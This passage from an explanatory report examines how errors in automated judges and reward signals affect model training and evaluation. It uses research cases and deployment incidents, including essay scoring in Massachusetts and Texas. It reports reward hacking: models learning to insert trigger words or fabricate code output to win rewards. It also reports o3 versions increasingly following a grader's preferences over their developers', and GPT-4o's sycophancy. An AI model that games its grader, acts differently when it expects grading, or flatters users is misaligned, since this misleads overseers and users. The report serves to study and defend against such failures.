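Flips to whole questions reduced performance by about one point or less, while flips within single answers reduced it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

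GRPO compares answers within a group, which helps explain the difference. If the rewards for all answers to a question are flipped, every advantage keeps its size but changes sign. With 10% of questions flipped, 90% of groups push the model in the right direction and 10% push it in the wrong one, so on average 80% of the signal remains.

Now suppose one answer in a group of eight is right, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of flipping each verdict. The judge then has a 52% chance of accepting at least one of the seven wrong answers. If it also accepts the right answer, the algorithm reinforces every accepted wrong answer as strongly as the right one. By the equation above, only about 66% of the signal remains on such a question, although J is 0.8 in both cases.

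Whole-question errors also became harmful as more questions were flipped. On Qwen3 8B, the average loss was under one point with up to 20% of questions flipped, about two points at 30%, and much larger from 40% onwards. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the paper's title overstates the certainty of its result. Plesner and colleagues also drew new flips each time a question came up. A real judge might get the same questions wrong every time, and their experiment doesn't test that.

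The experiments also included two real judges, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass its tests. With Qwen3 30B as the judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1. With Qwen3 4B, the score peaked at 70.4 early in training and then fell to 65.2, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. Each judge was used in only one run, and the experiment doesn't show which errors the model exploited.

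### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues designed errors that they could follow throughout training. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, in problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and the judge made a different kind of error in each run. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.6% and OLMo3-7B scored 16.2%.

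| Judge's error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
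| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors did fairly little damage, and the model could avoid the systematic rejections by changing its format. The three systematic false acceptances did far more harm, because the model could earn full reward without getting better at arithmetic.

The two trigger words had different effects because the model answered differently when it used each one. Under the "Certainly" rule, the model opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. The judge soon accepted almost everything, so the advantages shrank to zero and accuracy stopped rising. Under the "python" rule, the model wrote Python-like code, made up the code's output and gave that as its answer. Training reinforced this habit until the model almost never got a sum right.

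Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have under correct verdicts. It is positive if those outputs are better than the model's usual work and negative if they are worse. They trained OLMo3-7B with about 60 different three-word triggers and found that the outcome depended on both this number and how often the model used the phrase before training. Four examples show the pattern:

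| Trigger | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two triggers were about equally poor indicators of quality, but only the more common one ruined the model. The rarer phrase disappeared, probably because correct answers without it earned enough reward to become dominant before the phrase could spread.

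A judge's error must also raise the reward reliably for a model to exploit it. When the judge accepted outputs containing "python" only half the time, the model did not exploit the error and learned almost normally. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse, then started recovering after about 100 steps, but ended below normal. This is probably because a trigger that always works earns a reward of 1, which no honest strategy can beat. One that works half the time earns about 0.5, less than the 0.86 or so that a model earns once it has learned arithmetic.

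A judge that ruins some models can leave another unharmed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that ruined the other models had no effect on it.

### What this does to an error budget

In these experiments, the judge's error rate before training poorly predicted how much its errors would harm the trained model. One judge rejected every correct answer in English, so s was close to zero at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified, and both then learned arithmetic. Another pair of runs compared a judge that accepted near misses on both sides of the right value with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided judge made strictly fewer errors, but its models were less accurate, probably because training with it pushed their answers too high or too low.

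An error budget based on an average rate can therefore fail completely. Suppose that before training, 80% of a model's outputs are bad and the judge accepts 1% of those. These accepted bad outputs contribute 0.8 percentage points of risk, well within most budgets. If the model then learned to trigger the judge's error in every output and got 99.4% of its answers wrong, as Qwen did under the "python" rule, they would contribute 99.4 points.

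The average does limit the risk contribution, which can't grow more than M-fold if training makes no output more than M times as likely as before. For best-of-N selection, M = N, which gives the earlier bound for N drafts. Training has no fixed M. If a model goes from writing a phrase in 1% of its outputs to writing it in all of them, M is at least 100, and a penalty on the model's average change doesn't cap M. A budget for training therefore needs regular human checks on the current model's outputs.

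### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured an early version of this problem with numerical scores in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a large reward model's scores as the true reward, trained smaller reward models (proxies) to imitate those scores, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and later fell.

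They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Two formulas fitted the true reward, relative to its starting value:

- For best-of-N selection, it was d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, it was d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the true reward as d grows. Gao and colleagues fitted both numbers to the data, with different values for the two methods and for proxies of different sizes. Larger proxies allowed a higher peak in the true reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 drafts, and returns to its starting value when d is 5.

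These curves describe how the average declines, but a developer needs true scores to fit them, and the "true" reward in these experiments was itself a model's score. The curves also show that the theory of random error leaves out changes in the judge's error rates. With fixed s and f and a positive J, accuracy can only rise under the equation of Rad and colleagues, so for it to rise and then fall, the error rates must change as the model changes.

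### Error rates that shift during training

In the runs that accepted near misses, the false acceptance rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. The researchers had built that error into the judge, but a real judge's error rate can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the model gained credit for criteria it had not met before, and the share of this new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

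Judges that rely on the model's own answers can drift even faster. One common method rewards the answer that most of the model's attempts agree on. In a run by He and colleagues, also covered in Gupta and Joshi's review, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. The average reward kept rising because the model's answers became more consistent, though no more accurate.

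A shift can also occur without exploitation, because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to spot. If a model improved during training by as much as the gap between the two models in *Variation in Verification*, f would rise from 0.32 to 0.83. With s still at 0.90, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07 and learning would almost stop. This is only an illustration, since those rates come from two finished models. Gupta and Joshi say that for judges with an answer key or tests, the evidence for such a shift during training is still mostly indirect.

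Training does not always make a judge's errors more common. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which the original tests for a set of Python problems wrongly accepted some programs. These false acceptances raised the training reward, but they did not become more common over 800 steps or change accuracy on new problems.

### Models that aim at the grader

Egashira and colleagues' models had to produce a trigger by chance before training could reinforce it. A model that forms beliefs about what its judge rewards might not need to rely on chance. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

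A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do the task well behave alike whenever the grader rewards good work. To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it:

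| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version followed the grader in both cases, even when its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 points. Across 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, behaviour changed little. The trend varied between tests, and these versions of o3 never had the safety training that a released model would get.

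Beliefs about the grader shifted gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. Training the model to exploit its rewards increased the shift to 86 points.

This makes a judge's errors more dangerous in two ways. A model that reasons about its grader could exploit an error it never met in training, so the trigger's initial frequency would be a weaker guide to the risk. It could also behave well on a calibration set because it expects to be graded, and error rates measured there might not carry over to ordinary use. Højmark and colleagues did not test either possibility directly, but they warn that good results on safety tests would become less informative.

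Giving a model more varied tasks may not stop it from learning to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that this strategy earns reward on almost any task, so variety alone does not discourage it. A mathematical framework by van der Weij and colleagues (2026), *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, predicts that spreading the same amount of computing over more varied training favours general strategies of this kind.

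### Remedies and the errors they were tested on

Most proposed remedies have faced only one kind of error. These results come from Egashira and colleagues, *Noise-corrected GRPO* and other studies in Gupta and Joshi's review:

| Remedy | Errors in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the rewards using estimates of s and f | Random flips and real reward models | Gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code |
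| Have a small model recheck rejected answers | False rejections by an answer-checking program | Gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points |
| Retrain the judge on known triggers | False acceptances that the model discovered | Prevented all eight collapses |
| Repair the 18 worst sets of software tests | False acceptances of wrong programs | Removed about half of the false acceptances |
| Use correct verdicts on every tenth step | "Certainly" and near misses | Accuracy mostly recovered, but more slowly |
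| Use correct verdicts on every second step | "python" | Prevented collapse |

The correction in the first row resembles the Rogan–Gladen estimate and, like it, becomes noisy when J is small. In GRPO, it must be applied after the rewards are standardised within a group, because standardising would cancel it. Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed when the wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied. Neither correction has been tested on errors that a model can learn to trigger.

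Retraining the judges worked against the triggers the researchers already knew, but a new search found other triggers that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the 58 studies in the review tested any defence against such errors during training, each on a single task or a few models. No study has tested panels of judges in this way.

Occasional correct verdicts work because they reward good answers more than bad ones. Once every output contains "Certainly", the flawed judge accepts them all and gives them the same reward, so the model learns only on the steps with correct verdicts. It usually keeps using the trigger, however, and the flawed judge's false acceptance rate still rises to 1. By the end of training, that judge's scores no longer separate the model's good answers from its bad ones, so the developer needs a different judge or human labels to evaluate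 the finished model.

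## Surveys of practice and reported failures in deployed systems

Every correction and audit described so far needs human labels, and users of automated judges often collect few or none. Surveys show which checks researchers and benchmark makers report, and companies and public agencies have described some failures that got past such checks.

### How healthcare studies check their judges

Li and colleagues based their MedJUDGE framework on a review of 49 studies, published between 2023 and 2026, that used language models as judges in healthcare. The number of people who helped to validate the judge varied widely:

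| Human evaluators | Studies |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 1 to 4 | 21 |
| 5 to 19 | 10 |
| 20 or more | 5 |

These evaluators did three kinds of work. Some wrote or labelled reference answers, some rated the same outputs as the judge, and some looked over a sample of the judge's verdicts without an item-by-item comparison. The first two can give s and f if the evaluators cover enough good and bad outputs. The third can expose obvious mistakes but gives no error rates that a later correction could use.

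Only 13 of the 49 studies tested the judge for bias. Three checked whether answer order mattered, two checked whether the judge favoured its own outputs, and one checked the effect of length. None tested whether scores stayed the same over time, so a developer who calibrated one of these judges in January would have no evidence that s and f still held in June. About 40% of the studies did not publish their prompts, which makes their measurements hard to repeat.

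Reported agreement with experts was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Part of the shortfall on reasoning comes from disagreement among the experts themselves. In HealthBench, a test built with 262 physicians, agreement between models and physicians was 0.57 to 0.71 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and agreement between physicians was 0.57 to 0.73. More expert labels would make the estimates of s and f more precise, but the estimates would still depend on a doubtful reference.

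Only one of the 49 studies had a judge in production, and four more had a prototype. The review therefore describes how researchers validate judges and contains little about what hospitals do.

### Which errors benchmarks count

Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and three annotation studies. No benchmark separated out the variance that comes from prompt wording, temperature or the interactions between factors. Where benchmarks publish an interval, it usually covers one source of uncertainty:

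| What the published interval covers | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no interval) | SWE-bench, Tau-bench |
| Repeated runs on the same tasks | MLE-bench, PaperBench, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Vals.ai |
| The choice of test items | AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena |

Intervals based only on repeated runs can be far too narrow. If a model solves the same 53 of 89 tasks every time, the interval from repeated runs has zero width, while an interval that accounts for the choice of tasks is about ±10 points. Neither interval would show a judge's bias, although some of these benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, use software tests instead of a judge.

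Leaving out sources of uncertainty can change conclusions. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, and its published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects each model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Frontier developers describe their own tests in the system cards that accompany new models. Messing quotes the GPT-5 card from August 2025, in which OpenAI computes intervals by resampling "model attempts per problem" and warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Readers cannot work out from the warning how much wider the intervals should be.

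The comparison of scientific reviewers described earlier carried its judge's error rates into the headline result, and *XL-SafetyBench* partly did so by simulating label flips. AILuminate combined several judges in version 1.0, but since version 1.2 it has used a single evaluator trained by its publisher, MLCommons, which also funded Messing's work.

Singh and colleagues documented 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch, and only the top scorer's result became public. Messing projects that choosing the best of 27 versions would add about 10 rating points under human voting and about 41 with one automated judge and one prompt, assuming 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch.

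### Proposed reporting standards

The *LLJ Cards* template of Chehbouni and colleagues contains 45 questions for users of judges, divided into five cards on context, evaluation criteria, prototyping, the pipeline, and the evaluation of the judge. Several questions directly concern error, covering whether users tested the judge for validity and reliability, whether the test set included hard cases, how they computed the final score, and what harm could follow from wrong results or from decisions based on them.

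None of the questions covers the true and false acceptance rates, or whether the headline result accounts for them. A team could answer all 45 by reporting a correlation with human scores, which Chehbouni and colleagues say is what users typically measure. Landesberg's experiment showed that a respectable correlation can coexist with poor choices between answers to the same prompt. The template would still identify a team that had done no validation, which the healthcare review suggests is common.

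MedJUDGE requires that, before any use, changing the order of the answers or the scoring scale produce less than 5% variance in a judge's scores, and that the correlation between score and length be below 0.2 on samples of controlled quality. Li and colleagues call these thresholds starting points that still need testing on clinical tasks. Like bias-bounded evaluation, these tests measure consistency, not accuracy. The framework also requires expert validation, with quarterly recalibration for moderate-risk uses and continuous monitoring for high-risk ones.

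### Tracing noise at Airbnb

A company that compares versions of its own system every week needs to know whether a small change in the score is real. Saberidokht, in *From weeks to a day*, gives Airbnb's own account of this problem. The improvements that its engineers were looking for were typically worth one to three percent, and they found two sources of noise of a similar size:

- The judge's scores drifted by about one percent between runs on the same data.
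- A language model wrote the reference answers, and about three-quarters of them came out differently when it wrote them again.

The second source is a change in the reference answer between two evaluations. An unchanged output can then pass one week and fail the next, which is easy to mistake for a change in the system.

The engineers also noticed that more than half of the outputs from competing versions were identical. They began storing every reference answer and verdict. The pipeline now calls the judge only when the output, the judge's settings or the metric is new, and otherwise returns the stored result.

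Reusing stored verdicts for identical answers reduces the effect of the judge's random errors on a comparison between two versions. Suppose each version answers 1,000 questions, 600 of their answers are identical, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of getting any verdict wrong. If it judges every answer separately, its errors give the measured gap between the versions a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. If identical answers share a stored verdict, the errors on those answers cancel and the standard deviation falls to 0.85 points.

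Storing a judge's verdicts makes an evaluation repeatable but not more accurate. Every rerun reuses the stored verdicts, including the wrong ones, so it can no longer reveal that a verdict was uncertain. Airbnb's main safeguard is to check whether a conclusion holds with a different judge. That check can miss mistakes that the judges share, and Airbnb's account gives no error rates against human labels.

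### Essay scores in Massachusetts

A reported incident can show that a wrong score can lead to a wrong decision, but not how often this happens, because the record includes only failures that someone noticed, traced to the score and made public.

In July 2025, an elementary school teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some scores on the state's annual test, the MCAS, did not fit the students' essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge gave it a 6. The Boston.com article *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports the case from statements by the district and the state education department.

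The state scores essays with a computer system that learns from essays scored by humans. The department attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue, which it did not describe. They affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. The department said this amounted to one or two students per district, but 1,400 essays would average about ten per district. The testing contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and the problem was resolved by early August. The scores were still preliminary, and families usually receive full reports in the fall.

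Humans also score 10% of the essays as a check on the computer. If that sample was random, it should have contained about 140 of the affected essays, yet a teacher's complaint brought the problem to light. The department's statement does not explain why. Perhaps 140 large disagreements among 75,000 double-scored essays looked like ordinary differences between scorers. Crocker-Roberge suggested that 10% may be too little for high-stakes results. A search for long essays with a score of zero might have found the worst cases sooner than a larger random sample.

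The error rate was 0.19%, which would fit within almost any error budget based on an average. But an average doesn't show how large individual errors are, and one student's score was six points too low.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely cause was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment is that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

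The new signal came from people, not an automated judge, but training used it in the same way, as a stand-in for quality. It also shows how a reward can mislead even when it accurately measures what it was meant to measure. Suppose both signals are accurate, and an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply wins on quality alone, but the flattering reply wins once approval has more than a third of the weight in the total reward.

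A second failure occurred when OpenAI decided to release the update. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions.

By Sunday, April 27, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Neither statement estimates how many of them received harmful replies. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and would let behaviour problems block a release even when the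 metrics looked good.

Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. Saberidokht reports a milder version of this problem at Airbnb, where every component passed its own tests but the combined system behaved unexpectedly.

### A reward for goblins

The next case is closer to the trigger words in the training experiments. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in their metaphors. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and a reward signal encouraged the model to adopt it during training. OpenAI audited that signal by comparing outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The outputs with the words scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The signal scored the model's responses, as an automated judge does, though OpenAI does not say how the signal was computed.

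ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins first drew attention in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, when its use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. OpenAI did not find this alarming. The increase was larger after GPT-5.4, and a second analysis showed that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT, which led the investigators to the reward.

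During training, the error spread beyond the setting where the reward applied, and mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes this to the habit carrying over from one setting to the other, and to later training that reused some of the model's own outputs as examples. An error budget that covered only the 2.5% of responses with the Nerdy personality would have missed a third of the goblin mentions.

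To remove the habit, OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, deleted the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress the words.

The harm here was trivial, and the error was unusually easy to see because "goblin" is a rare word that anyone can count. The bias from a reward that slightly favoured overconfident answers could spread in the same way, but a word search would not find it.

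### Rescored tests in Texas

Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated engine to score longer written answers on its STAAR state tests, and humans review about a quarter of the scores. Districts can ask for a human to rescore an answer. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that districts made 64,489 such requests for reading tests in spring 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores as a result. Computers had originally assigned about 7,700 (58%) of these, and humans the rest.

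These figures do not show that the engine is less accurate than people. If three-quarters of the rescored answers were originally scored by computer, the same share as for all answers, rescoring would have raised about 16% of the computer's scores and 35% of the humans'. The real share is unknown, and humans may have received harder answers. Districts also have an incentive to pick answers that look underscored.

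A court considered a similar argument when Texas districts challenged the state. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that scores rose on about a third of the Dallas district's rescored tests. The chief justice was not persuaded that the increases proved the scoring faulty, and wrote that such questions "do not lend themselves to precise scores". The objection is reasonable because two careful readers can differ by a point on the same essay, but it applies less well when an essay's score changes from 0 to 6, as in Lowell.

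*11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) describes another Texas rescoring, in which the state gave about 27,200 students extra credit in September 2026 for very short typed answers. The change affected 1.7% of the exams reviewed and raised the official A-to-F ratings of nine schools and five districts. The state's education agency said its automated engine had graded none of these answers, but the case still shows how a scoring error can affect later decisions. Because the ratings have cutoffs, a small correction was enough to move schools that were close to a boundary.

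The requests are also rare evidence of errors that nobody had looked for. Districts made 2,758 requests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the rise to districts learning about automated scoring and the review process, not to worse scoring. The number of raised scores doubled between 2025 and 2026. The roughly 43,000 additional requests produced about 6,650 additional corrections, or one for every six or seven requests. If scoring was about as reliable in 2025 as in 2026, thousands of 2025 scores that a second reader would have raised probably still stand because no one requested a review.
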